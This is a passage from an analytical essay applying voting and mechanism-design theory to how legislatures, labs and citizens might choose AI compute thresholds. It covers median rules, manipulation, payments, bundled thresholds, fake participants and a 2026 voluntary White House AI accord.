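However, a rank rule treats a frightened citizen's report the same as one from a company that wants to burden its competitors. If a dominant lab asked for 10^24 because its smaller rivals couldn't afford the tests, the lowest-report rule would set the threshold there.

### Choosing the fixed reports from experience

A legislature can be more precise if it has some idea of what participants are likely to want. Five participants choosing among the six whole powers from 23 to 28 could use any of 126 efficient generalized medians. Gershkov and colleagues count 47,698,420 such rules for the 1991 vote on the capital of reunited Germany, with 658 voters and four options. Their two papers work out which of these rules has the lowest expected loss.

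For squared distance, the reasoning goes one step at a time. Suppose the threshold stands at 25 and the participants must decide whether to raise it to 26. Those with peaks above 25.5 gain from the move, and the further above 25.5 they are, the more they gain. Those below 25.5 lose in the same way. Let *C* be the average peak that the legislature expects among the participants above 25.5, and *c* the average it expects among those below. The move is worthwhile if the share of participants in favor is at least

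(25.5 − *c*) ÷ (*C* − *c*).

A simple majority is right only if both groups are, on average, equally far from the dividing line. If the legislature expects the groups to average 26.5 and 23.5, the formula requires a two-thirds majority. Three labs out of five wouldn't be enough, and the threshold would stay at 25. The legislature sets the required shares before anyone reports, so the rule stays strategyproof.

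If the legislature thinks every peak between 23 and 28 is equally likely, the formula gives required shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for the five steps. With five participants, these shares are equivalent to fixed reports at 24, 25, 26 and 27. The evenly spaced rule is therefore the best strategyproof rule for squared distance when the legislature has no reason to expect one peak more than another.

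Poor forecasts lead to poor thresholds. In the example, the peaks of participants below 25.5 average 24.5, and the peaks of those above it average about 26.8. With these averages, the formula would have required only 43% support, and the threshold would have risen to 26. By insisting on two-thirds, the legislature raises the total squared distance from 7.25 to 11.25. Nobody has gained a reason to lie, but interested parties have a reason to influence the forecast.

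Gershkov and colleagues also found that with many participants, the best strategyproof rule does almost as well as a planner who knew everybody's true preferences. The result assumes that views are independent draws from a known distribution. In that case the legislature could predict the best threshold fairly well without asking anyone. Views about AI are more likely to move together, for instance after a serious accident. Their 2016 paper shows that when views are correlated in this way, no single majority requirement comes close to the ideal, even in a very large group, so the required share has to change along the scale.

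Some American states already have rules like this for taxes. In Nebraska, according to Gershkov and colleagues, a simple majority of the legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices. A larger increase, up to 5%, needs a three-quarters majority, and anything above 5% needs a referendum. A law on AI could let a simple majority of a commission raise a compute threshold slightly, and require more support for a tenfold increase. The starting threshold would then matter a good deal, because a commission that began at 10^25 would find it harder to reach 10^27 than one that began at 10^26.

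A legislature that distrusts all forecasts can instead limit the worst-case loss on a scale of fixed length. In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) studied how well strategyproof rules estimate the average of a large population. Their answer also applies to welfare, because the squared gap between the threshold and the average equals the avoidable squared loss per participant. On a scale from 0 to 1, this squared gap can be as large as 1/4 under the median. The evenly spaced rule lowers that maximum to 1/16, the lowest that any choice of fixed reports can achieve.

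On a scale from 10^23 to 10^28 FLOP, these figures mean that the median can miss the average exponent by up to 2.5, a factor of about 316 in FLOP. The evenly spaced rule can miss it by at most 1.25, a factor of about 18. The median does worst when slightly more than half the population wants 10^23 and the rest want 10^28. It then picks 10^23, although the average exponent is close to 25.5.

None of these methods reveals whether a particular panel, on a particular occasion, has ten times as much at stake as anybody else.

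### Paying to move the threshold

Payments could reveal how strongly each participant cares about the threshold. In a Clarke mechanism, named after the economist Edward Clarke, each participant reports its preferred threshold and how many dollars it loses for every step away from that threshold. An official picks the threshold with the smallest total reported loss. Each participant then pays for the loss its report imposed on the others.

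Suppose a step costs the panel $100 million and everyone else $10 million. The official picks 24, where the other four lose $95 million between them. Without the panel, the official could have picked 26.5, where they would lose only $25 million. The panel therefore pays the $70 million difference and avoids a loss of $250 million. If a step really cost the panel only $10 million, exaggerating tenfold would save it $25 million but still cost it $70 million, so telling the truth would be better. The others pay nothing, because removing any one of them would leave the threshold at 24.

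Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that similar payments would make even the midpoint rule strategyproof. Each participant would pay according to how far its report moved the midpoint. If the panel reported 23 instead of 24, the threshold would move half a step toward the panel's peak, and the panel would pay an additional amount equal to the value of that half step.

The payments must go to someone outside the group. If the labs received the panel's $70 million, they would have a reason to overstate their losses to increase the bill. The economists Drexl and Kleiner studied yes-or-no decisions and counted money that leaves the group as a cost. In their model, the best rule is majority voting with no payments. In the example, the scheme would still be better than the median if the $70 million disappeared, because the total cost would be $165 million instead of $275 million. If the money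 went to a public treasury, much of it wouldn't be lost.

Differences in wealth are a more basic problem. A citizens' panel doesn't have $70 million. Suppose a dollar matters ten times as much to its members as it does to the labs' shareholders. The panel and a lab would then put the same dollar value on a step that hurts the panel ten times as much as it hurts the lab. The panel would truthfully report $10 million, and the official would pick 26.5, the same threshold as under the median. The reported sums reflect both how much people care and how much money they have, and the official can't separate the two.

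Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that ethical considerations often rule out money in political decisions, as legal ones do for organ donation. The ethical objection is particularly strong here because the scheme would charge people for protection from a danger that others create. People who aren't on the panel, including anyone not yet born, couldn't pay at all.

Clarke payments also don't stop groups from misreporting together. Labs B and C could each claim to lose $1 billion for every step below 27. The official would then pick 27, and neither lab would pay anything, because the other's claim alone would have produced the same result. Under the median rule, B and C couldn't raise the threshold by misreporting together unless they paid Lab A to join them.

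Gershkov and colleagues mention a possible substitute for money. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many separate decisions can partly replace payments. If participants can claim a high stake in only a few decisions, they have to save those claims for the ones they care about most. But the method approaches the ideal outcome only as the number of linked decisions becomes very large, and a commission on AI might set only a handful of thresholds in a decade.

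## Two-peaked preferences and bundles of thresholds

The proof that honesty is safe under the median assumes single-peaked preferences, which a company might not have. Suppose testing would cost Lab A $20 million a year at any threshold below 28, but Lab A would gain $4 million a year in extra business for each smaller rival that also had to test. At 28 nobody has to test, so Lab A loses nothing. At 27 only Lab A has to test, and it loses $20 million. Each further step down makes one more rival test, so Lab A's loss shrinks to $16 million at 26, $12 million at 25 and $4 million at 23. Lab A likes 28 best, but it prefers 25 to 27.

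The other four peaks are still 24, 25, 27 and 27. If Lab A honestly reports 28, the median is 27, which is the lab's worst outcome. If it reports 23 instead, the median is 25, and the lab saves $8 million a year.

Lab A can move the median only within the interval from 25 to 27, the two middle reports of the other four. A participant with a single peak always gets the best number in such an interval by reporting its peak. Lab A's favorite lies above the interval, so reporting it would give a median of 27, but the best number for Lab A in the interval is 25. To know when lying would help, Lab A has to guess what the others will report.

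Majority voting doesn't settle the matter either, because whichever of 25, 27 and 28 the group picks, a majority prefers one of the others. The panel, the regulator and Lab A prefer 25 to 27, everyone except Lab A prefers 27 to 28, and the three labs prefer 28 to 25.

A lab that wants the lowest possible threshold to burden its rivals, as critics of the 10^25 proposal suspect, does no harm to the rule, because its peak is at 23 and it has no reason to hide that. But a participant that prefers both low and high thresholds to those in between may gain by lying. This could be a company, but it could also be a citizens' panel with a peak at 24 that prefers no threshold at all to a weak one that delays a better law, and so ranks 28 above 27. With the original five peaks this would be harmless, because the panel can move the median only between 26.5 and 27. It would gain by lying only in other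 situations, for example if the two middle reports of the others were 27 and 28.

The surveys and public statements of 2024 to 2026 don't show whether any real participant has two-peaked preferences, because they give at most one preferred number per party, which can't show a second peak.

### How much of a second peak a rule can bear

*Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) identifies the largest set of preferences under which a given generalized median rule stays strategyproof. If every participant has some influence at every point on the scale, preferences must meet two conditions. First, a participant's preferences must be single-peaked over the outcomes that are still possible after its honest report. Second, any outcome that the report rules out must be worse for the participant than the possible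 outcomes between it and the participant's peak. The ranking of the ruled-out outcomes among themselves doesn't matter. The theorem covers scales with separate steps, such as whole powers of ten. *Single-peakedness and strategy-proofness of generalized median voter schemes* (Berga, 2002) gives a similar result for continuous scales.

An example from Barberà and colleagues shows why the second condition is necessary. Two participants choose among four options in a row, and the rule has one fixed report, at the third. One participant wants the first option. The other likes the fourth best, then the first, then the second, and the third least. If the second participant reports honestly, only the third and fourth options are possible, and its preferences over those two have a single peak. But the outcome is the third option, which it likes least. If it had reported the first option instead, the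 outcome would have been the first, its second choice.

*Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability* (Arribillaga and Massó, 2016) uses conditions like these to rank the rules in Moulin's family. It calls one rule at least as manipulable as another if every preference that could give a participant reason to lie under the second could also do so under the first. For five participants and six fixed reports, the comparison depends on two ranges, one from the lowest fixed report to the highest and one from the second lowest to the second highest. A rule is at least as manipulable as another exactly when each of its ranges contains the other's corresponding range.

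| Rule | Six fixed reports | Lowest to highest | Second to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 23, 23, 23, 28, 28, 28 | 23–28 | 23–28 |
| Second-lowest report | 23, 23, 23, 23, 28, 28 | 23–28 | 23–28 |
| Evenly spaced | 23, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28 | 23–28 | 24–27 |
| Lowest report | 23, 23, 23, 23, 23, 28 | 23–28 | 23 only |
| Median kept between 25 and 26 | 25, 25, 25, 26, 26, 26 | 25–26 | 25–26 |

The median and the second-lowest report are in the most manipulable class. Whatever one participant reports, the others can bring about any outcome from 23 to 28, so every departure from single-peakedness gives a participant a reason to lie in some situation. The evenly spaced rule is less manipulable. Under it, a lab with a peak at 26.5 can prefer 28 to 27.5 and still have no reason to lie, provided it prefers 27 to both, because its honest report keeps the outcome at 27 or below.

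In the opening example, Lab A would still gain by reporting 23 under all five rules in the table, though under the evenly spaced rule it would save only $4 million. Less manipulable rules also respond less to what participants want. When preferences can have a second peak, a rule with a fixed report inside the range may pick that number even when every participant would prefer the same alternative. The ranking also compares rules by the kinds of preferences that can give a participant a reason to lie, not by how many situations give them one. Arribillaga and Massó describe a situation in which a participant can manipulate a rule that ranks as less manipulable than the median but can't manipulate the median itself.

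The median does much better when an official sees only peaks and so doesn't know whether the regulator would rather be one step too high or one step too low. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, looked for rules whose choice never loses a majority vote to a rejected alternative, however lopsided the participants' single-peaked preferences are. They proved that the median is the only efficient rule that meets this standard and is unaffected by changes in the most extreme reports. A legislature therefore has a reason to use the median if it expects lopsided preferences, but to space out the fixed reports if it expects second peaks.

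### When the legislature knows who has a dip

Lab A's preferences are single-dipped: one number, 27, is worst, and outcomes improve in both directions from it. In *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024) studied groups in which some members have a peak, others have a dip, and everyone knows which is which. They proved that every strategyproof rule for such groups works in two steps. First, the members with peaks narrow the choice to one option or two neighboring ones. If two remain, the members with dips help decide between them.

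Suppose only whole powers of ten are possible. The rule might put 25 and 26 on a shortlist and let Lab A pick one if two of the four participants with peaks want 25 or less and the other two want 26 or more. Lab A picks 25 and has no reason to misstate its dip. The other four can change the shortlist only by moving the outcome away from their own peaks.

Lab A has very little influence, and it would have none on a continuous scale, because no two numbers would be adjacent. The method also requires the legislature to know that Lab A profits when its rivals have to test, which Lab A is unlikely to admit. If any participant might have either kind of preference, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility applies again, according to earlier work that Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues cite.

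It may be easier to remove the second peak. If a revenue condition like the one in the American state laws exempts small rivals at every threshold, Lab A no longer gains by burdening them, and its costs can only grow as the threshold falls and covers more of its own models. Its preferences then have a single peak at 28. Another way is to restrict reports to between 23 and 27. Lab A then couldn't hope for a full exemption, and its best available number would be 23. It would report 23 honestly, and the median would be 25, the same threshold that its lie produced. But the group could no longer choose 28, even if everyone wanted it.

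### Several thresholds at once

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted different risk thresholds for different harms. A law might set one for biological weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for models that escape their developers' control. The simplest way to extend the median to several thresholds is for each participant to report a number for every harm and for an official to find the median for each harm separately.

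Taking the median on each item separately is strategyproof (no participant can gain by lying) if every participant's preferences are single-peaked on each item and separable. Separable means that a participant's ranking of the numbers for one item doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the others. The three-step proof for a single median then applies to each item. *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti) defines a version of single-peakedness for several items and proves that, when every combination is a possible outcome, every strategyproof rule is a generalized median. *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981) shows that, with separable preferences, a strategyproof rule that adopts any combination everybody wants has to treat the items independently. The number for biological weapons can then depend only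 on the reports about biological weapons, so the rule can't trade one item against another.

Without such trades, everyone can lose. Suppose three participants each want to tighten one of the three thresholds by a full step and leave the other two alone. Their peaks are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On every item two of the three reports are 0, so the item-by-item median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from each peak. If the group tightened every threshold by a third of a step, the distance would be

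√((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.82

for each participant. All three would prefer that outcome, but no participant can bring it about by changing only its own report. On a single scale the median never wastes an opportunity of this kind.

Nehring and Puppe's *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules* gives a version with yes-or-no decisions. Each of three participants supports a different one of three measures. If each participant gains 3 from its own measure and loses 1 from each of the others, adopting all three would leave everyone better off by 1, yet each measure fails by two votes to one. Nehring and Puppe proved that a better rule can't fix this, because with three or more decisions, a strategyproof rule is efficient only if it is almost dictatorial, meaning that one participant makes at least one decision alone and can block either the yes or the no on every other.

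With two items and an odd number of participants, the item-by-item median is always efficient. Border and Jordan claimed otherwise in the published version of their paper, and Nehring and Puppe corrected them. The median is also the only efficient, strategyproof rule that treats all participants alike, so the more cautious ranks that a legislature might use on a single scale can be inefficient with two items. Suppose, for example, that three participants want thresholds of 25 for biological weapons and 27 for cyberattacks, and two want the reverse. The second-lowest report is 25 on both items. If each participant cares most about the item on which it wants 27, all five would prefer 27 on both. The legislature might still choose 25 for the sake of people who aren't among the five.

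Item-by-item medians are also less secure against groups that lie together. The three participants in the earlier example could agree to report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and all be better off. But if the first two secretly go back to their honest reports, the outcome becomes (1/3, 1/3, 0), which is closer to both their peaks, at a distance of 0.75. The third participant is then 1.11 away, worse off than if everyone had been honest. *Single-Peakedness and Coalition-Proofness* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1998) proves that generalized medians over several items are coalition-proof, meaning roughly that any joint lie which benefits a group gives some of its members a reason to break the agreement. This offers less protection if the participants can sign a contract or watch one another report.

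### A compute trigger and its safeguards

A compute trigger is unlikely to be separable from the safeguards it brings into force, though thresholds for different harms might be roughly separable from each other. A developer may accept a trigger of 10^25 FLOP if it only has to file a report, but not if it has to guard every such model against foreign intelligence services. A regulator may want either heavy safeguards for a few very large models or light safeguards for many, but dislike heavy safeguards for many. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise ties its safeguards to its thresholds.

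To see what goes wrong, let the safeguards run from level 1 (light) to level 5 (heavy). The panel wants level 5, the regulator and Lab C want 4, Lab A wants 2 and Lab B wants 1. The median is 4. The trigger peaks are the original ones, but Lab A's peak of 26.5 now assumes that it also gets its preferred safeguards. Its ideal trigger rises by a quarter of a step for each extra level:

ideal trigger = 26.5 + (safeguard level − 2) ÷ 4.

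At level 4, Lab A would rather have a trigger of 27. If it honestly reports its favorite combination, a trigger of 26.5 and level 2, it gets 26.5 and level 4. If it instead reports a trigger of 27, it gets 27 and level 4, which it prefers.

A more sophisticated rule wouldn't solve this in general. Border and Jordan considered preferences in which a participant's loss grows with the square of the distance from its peak, and allowed small interactions between items. They found that the only strategyproof rules that always adopt a combination that is everyone's first choice are dictatorships. The result assumes that participants could have any preferences of this form, so it might not apply to a legislature that knew exactly how triggers and safeguards interact for each participant, but such a legislature would have little need for the reports.

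### Reporting a range

Some participants may find it easier to name a range of tolerable thresholds than a single number. A legislature might also want the result to be a range, for example to limit how far an agency can move a threshold without new legislation.

Accepting every threshold that a majority tolerates can leave a gap. Suppose three participants tolerate 23–28, 24–25 and 26–27. A majority accepts 24.5 and 26.5, but only one participant accepts 25.5. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2026) proposes endpoint rules, which rank the lower ends and the upper ends separately and pick one of each by its rank. Picking the median of each gives 24–27, which includes 25.5 because two participants tolerate some lower number and two tolerate some higher one. Miller developed the idea for legal questions such as defamation, where a court must decide which statements a community finds damaging,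 and argues that judging each case by a separate majority leads to incoherent results.

In the five-participant example, the ranges might be as follows.

| Participant | Lowest tolerable | Highest tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panel | 23 | 25 |
| Regulator | 24 | 26 |
| Lab A | 26 | 27 |
| Lab B | 26 | 28 |
| Lab C | 26.5 | 28 |
| Median | 26 | 27 |

The most permissive endpoint rule would take the lowest lower end and the highest upper end, which gives 23–28.

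The theory assumes that each participant has a favorite range and likes a range less as its ends move away from those of the favorite. Under this assumption, Miller and Yu (2026) prove a counterpart of Moulin's theorem in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*. The anonymous, strategyproof rules are those that take the median of the participants' ranges and a list of fixed ranges, with one more fixed range than there are participants. Averaging the ends isn't strategyproof, since participants could exaggerate each end just as they exaggerate a single number.

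Yu also proves that the plain median of each end is the only one of these rules that is efficient when the number of participants is odd, and that none of them is efficient when it is even. On a single scale, adding a fixed report could make up for a missing fifth or seventh participant, but no fixed range can do that here. Suppose two of four participants want 23–28 and the other two want exactly 25. Taking the second-lowest report at each end gives 23–25. If the first two care more about the upper end and the other two mind low numbers more than high ones, all four would prefer 25–28. A body that reports ranges should therefore have an odd number of members.

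Here too, participants can gain by coordinating false reports. If three participants want 24–27, 25–28 and 25–27, the median range is 25–27. But if the first cares mainly about the lower end and the second about the upper end, both gain by reporting 24–28, which then becomes the median range. Yu finds that the only rules that prevent such deals either fix one end in advance or depend on a single participant's report.

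A range also doesn't settle which threshold applies. If an official takes the midpoint of 26–27, the threshold is 26.5. But if Lab A secretly prefers 26.8, it can report 26–27.6, which raises the median upper end to 27.6 and the midpoint to 26.8. The proofs apply to participants who care about the range itself, as they might if it limits an agency's powers, but not to those who see it as a step toward one number. Miller also distinguishes a judgment about what is acceptable from a preference about policy. A regulator could sincerely judge 26 tolerable and still want 25, so the form should specify which one to report.

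A group can get a range without asking anyone to report one. Some of the rules that Nakada and Yoshimura study drop a set number of reports from each end and return the range from the lowest to the highest remaining report. Dropping the lowest and highest of the original five reports leaves 25–27.

### What each remedy gives up

The most direct way to deal with linked items is to settle all but one of them in advance. A legislature could write the safeguards into law and let a commission choose only the compute trigger, using the median of the reports. With the safeguards fixed, Lab A has one ideal trigger and no reason to hide it, and the median again protects against groups that coordinate their reports, as it does on a single scale. But the commission can't trade lighter safeguards for a lower trigger, even if all its members would welcome it. The dispute over safeguards also moves to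 the legislature, where lobbying decides it and no strategyproof rule applies.

Another way is to combine the items into packages, ordered from lenient to strict, and take the median package. In the example with three harms, each package could tighten all three thresholds equally. Every participant would prefer a third of a step, report it honestly and get it, which is the improvement that the item-by-item median missed. But if all three participants wanted (1, 0, 0), the item-by-item median would give them that, while the packages would still give them a third of a step on everything. Whoever writes the list of packages therefore decides which agreements are possible. The list must also suit the participants, because someone who prefers the packages at both ends to those in the middle has two peaks again.

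A milder version lets participants vote item by item but rules out some combinations. If the law required at least one of the three thresholds to become stricter, the three medians of 0 would produce the one forbidden result. *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) shows that strategyproof rules for restricted sets of combinations are still generalized medians, but must meet an extra condition that keeps the separate results compatible.

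The group can also decide in sequence. If it settles the safeguards at level 4 first, Lab A can honestly report 27 for the trigger. Participants can't gain by misreporting in the last vote, but they might in an earlier one. Suppose the regulator reports level 3 for the safeguards instead of 4. The median safeguard level would drop to 3, Lab A's ideal trigger would drop from 27 to 26.75, and the group's trigger would drop with it. The regulator would gain if it cares much more about the trigger than about the safeguards. Reversing the order would create different opportunities to gain by misreporting, so the participants would also have a reason to fight over the order.

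Setting the safeguards in law first is probably the least bad of these options for a compute trigger, since the legislature has to define the duties anyway. The case for bundling is weaker for separate harms, because a package that tightens every threshold together ignores the differences between the harms. Taking the median for each threshold separately preserves those differences, but it may leave every participant worse off than another set of thresholds would.

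## Who is counted, and who can leave

Every rule so far takes the list of participants as given, but whoever controls that list may be able to move the threshold further than any participant could by misreporting. In the running example, with peaks at 24, 25, 26.5, 27 and 27 as powers of ten, the median is 26.5, and Labs B and C can't raise it by misreporting. If two more participants join and honestly report 28, the seven reports are 24, 25, 26.5, 27, 27, 28 and 28, and the median is 27. That is the threshold Labs B and C want, so they would have good reason to recruit the newcomers, who might be subsidiaries, trade associations or customers.

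### One vote per group

One defense is to count groups instead of participants. Suppose the citizens' panel, the regulator and the labs each have one vote, and the labs' vote is the median of their own reports, which is 27. The three votes are then 24, 25 and 27, and the threshold is their median, 25. If a hundred more labs joined and reported 28, the labs' vote would rise to 28, but the threshold would still be 25.

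Under this rule, a lab still can't gain by misreporting its peak. A lab whose peak is below its group's median can raise that median but can't lower it. The other two votes keep the threshold in the interval from 24 to 25, at the number closest to the labs' vote. If the labs' vote is already above that interval, raising it changes nothing. Otherwise, raising it can only move the threshold further above what the lab wants. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a lab whose peak is above its group's median.

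A legislature could also give some reports more weight. If the panel's report counts three times, the list becomes 24, 24, 24, 25, 26.5, 27 and 27, and the median is again 25. The weighted median is strategyproof as long as the law fixes the weights in advance. Neither method is anonymous, since swapping the panel's report with Lab C's could change the result.

The parties would then fight over which groups get a vote. If the labs persuade the legislature that cloud companies and app developers each deserve one, and both vote for 27, the five votes are 24, 25, 27, 27 and 27. The threshold rises to 27, which is higher than the plain median of the original five reports.

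Careful grouping can let a minority set the threshold. Suppose five of nine participants want 24 and four want 28, so the plain median is 24. An official could form three groups of three and put two of the participants who want 28 in each of two groups. The group medians would then be 28, 28 and 24, and the threshold, which is the median of those, would be 28. With 25 groups of 25 people, 169 of the 625, or 27%, could set the threshold this way. Politicians use the same arithmetic when they draw electoral districts to favor their party. A legislature can make this harder to do by basing the groups on facts that are difficult to change, such as who has to run the tests and who enforces the duty.

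### False names

Inventing participants is easier than recruiting real ones. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) studies false-name manipulation, in which one participant submits several reports under different identities, for example by opening extra email accounts. In the paper's example, three people want 1, 2 and 3. If the one who wants 1 adds two invented people who agree, the median moves from 2 to 1. A rule is false-name-proof if a participant can never do better than to report its peak once.

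Todo and colleagues proved that the only rules that are false-name-proof, anonymous and Pareto efficient have the form

med(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, *a*, …, *a*),

with *n* − 1 copies of a single fixed report *a*, which stays the same however many reports come in. The outcome is *a* whenever it lies between the lowest and highest reports. Otherwise it is the report closest to *a*. With *a* at 26, the example gives 26, and a million extra reports of 28 would leave it there. The median rule isn't in this family, because it has fixed reports at both ends of the range.

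A small example shows why the fixed reports have to be equal. One participant wants 25 and another wants 26, and the rule for two names has one fixed report, 24. The median of 24, 25 and 26 is 25. Suppose the rule for three names had fixed reports of 24 and 28. The participant who wants 26 could then report under two names, and the median of 24, 25, 26, 26 and 28 would be 26. If both fixed reports were 24, the median would stay at 25 even with the second name.

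The drawback of this protection is that the result does not depend on how many people hold each view. If 99 of 100 participants want 27 and one wants 24, the rule with *a* at 26 still gives 26. The total distance from the participants' peaks is then 101, compared with 3 at the median. Todo and colleagues proved that the worst-case ratio for total distance grows in proportion to the number of participants under every false-name-proof rule, even one that uses a lottery. For the largest distance, requiring a false-name-proof rule does not worsen the best possible ratio, which is still 2, or 1.5 with a lottery.

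Theorists know less about options that don't lie on a single line. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) describes false-name-proof rules for one family of networks and calls the state of knowledge "highly preliminary". But a body that can check identities doesn't need false-name-proof rules and can keep the median. Checking identities is easy for a committee of five known organizations but may be very hard for an open consultation.

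### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, repealed its net neutrality rules. These had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million public comments on the repeal. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

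About 8.5 million came from a campaign that the broadband industry had funded. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), the industry paid marketing firms more than $4 million to find supporters of repeal, which works out at roughly 50 cents per fake comment. The firms used real people's names and personal details without their consent, as Law & Crime reported. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

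The FCC wasn't holding a vote, so the fakes may not have affected its decision. If it had been taking the median of numerical reports, invented people would have outnumbered real ones by about four to one. The two campaigns might have partly canceled each other out, but an agency can't rely on opposing frauds being the same size. Penalties are also hard to draft, because the broadband companies apparently didn't know about the fraud. A ban on knowingly submitting false reports could miss a company that pays a contractor for each name collected and benefits from fraud it didn't order.

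### Who would have to be paid

Side payments undo the median's protection against groups that misreport together. Labs B and C could, for example, pay Lab A to report 27.

If a step on the scale is worth $10 million to each participant, Labs B and C could offer up to $10 million between them, and Lab A would accept anything above the $5 million it loses. But the panel and the regulator would also lose $5 million each, and together they could match any offer if they had the money and were allowed to spend it this way. The median minimizes total distance, so when a step is worth the same to everybody, those who lose from a change lose at least as much in total as the others gain. The bribe works because companies can easily pay one another, while a citizens' panel can hardly pay a lab to stay honest. The payment might not look like a bribe if it took the form of an investment or discounted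 computing power.

The choice of rule determines whom the labs would have to buy.

| Rule | Threshold | After two extra labs report 28 | Who must switch to 27 to raise it to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 26.5 | 27 | Any one of panel, regulator and Lab A |
| Median of three groups | 25 | 25 | Panel or regulator |
| Single fixed report at 26 | 26 | 26 | All three of panel, regulator and Lab A |

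Under the plain median, a deal with Lab A is enough. Under grouping, that deal achieves nothing, so the labs would have to bribe an official or a citizens' panel, which is riskier. With the single fixed report, the labs would have to buy off everyone who wants a threshold below 27.

### Refusing the result

A lab can refuse to follow a voluntary agreement if it dislikes the result. Suppose any lab that leaves uses its own preferred threshold while the others keep to the agreed one. Labs B and C prefer 27 to the agreed 26.5, so they leave. If the other three vote again, the median of 24, 25 and 26.5 is 25. Lab A prefers 26.5, so it leaves too, and the agreement then covers only the panel and the regulator, who don't train models.

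Being able to leave can also give participants a reason to lie. Suppose Lab A's preferred threshold is 26.5, but Labs B and C will only accept 26.8 or more. If Lab A reports 26.5, they leave, but if it reports 26.8, that becomes the threshold and they stay. Lab A gains by misreporting if it would rather have a threshold of 26.8 that the other labs follow than one of 26.5 that they ignore. The proof that honesty is safe no longer applies, because Lab A cares about who follows the threshold as well as what it is.

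The labs could avoid departures by adopting only what all of them accept. They would start at 28, which represents no limit, and lower the threshold until one of them objected. Labs B and C would object to anything below 27, so the result would be 27. This unanimity rule picks the highest report. It is strategyproof and is also the false-name-proof rule whose fixed report is 28. In every false-name-proof rule, the fixed report works like a status quo. The group leaves it only if everyone wants to move in the same direction, and moves only as far as the least willing participant wants. If Lab C wanted no limit, unanimity would give 28, while the median would still be 26.5.

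Enforcement lets a group set a threshold that some members would otherwise leave over. At $10 million a step, Lab B loses $5 million under a threshold of 26.5, so it will stay if the penalty for leaving is more than that. To keep it in at 25, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of government contracts.

An easier method is to have the agreement take effect only if every lab signs. A lab that refuses then can't benefit from the others' restraint, because the others aren't bound either. Lab B's peak is half a step from 26.5 and a full step from 28, so it would sign. It would still sign if the threshold were lower, as long as it stayed above 26. But every lab now has a veto, and Lab B might threaten to use it unless the others accept 27. Requiring only two of the three signatures would remove the veto, but each lab might then hope to be the one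 that stays out.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord is less than 400 words long and has four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports that the companies are to set up internal safety controls, with a team to run them, an outside auditor to check them and a board committee to oversee the work. None of these is a numerical threshold, and the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this isn't the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can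 Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He and the head of Nvidia gathered support among the companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the accord, but their companies didn't sign. Zuckerberg described it as a start and "an accord that the whole industry could come to". If every company has to accept an accord, it can't require more than the least willing company will agree to. Deutscher notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, as one would expect under a unanimity rule, though the companies may also have thought that these were sensible first steps.

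On 3 December the White House published dates for the commitments. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. But it is harder for a company to dispute whether it hired an auditor on time than whether its controls are "robust". The dates therefore make it easier to see who has dropped out, which matters if companies will keep their promises only as long as their rivals do.

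The government also has a separate, unpublished voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has left the framework because they haven't read its terms. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

The accord leaves open the possibility of stronger enforcement through law. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes it as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Companies could not refuse to be bound by a law, so legislators would not have to limit its terms to what every company accepts.

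### Labs, citizens and people abroad

Labs have a claim to a vote because they would have to carry out the tests and know best what the tests cost. They may also be more willing to comply with a threshold they helped to choose. But they can explain their costs as witnesses without having a vote, and if each lab had one, a company could gain another by spinning off a laboratory. Most of the harm from an accident would also fall on people outside the labs. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center made a similar complaint about the White House accord, telling the Associated Press that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. The experts surveyed in 2024 wanted companies to share in setting thresholds but not to set them alone. Under a binding law, the case for giving labs a vote seems weak, since testimony can convey most of what they know. Under a voluntary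 agreement, a vote matters little because each lab can refuse the result either way.

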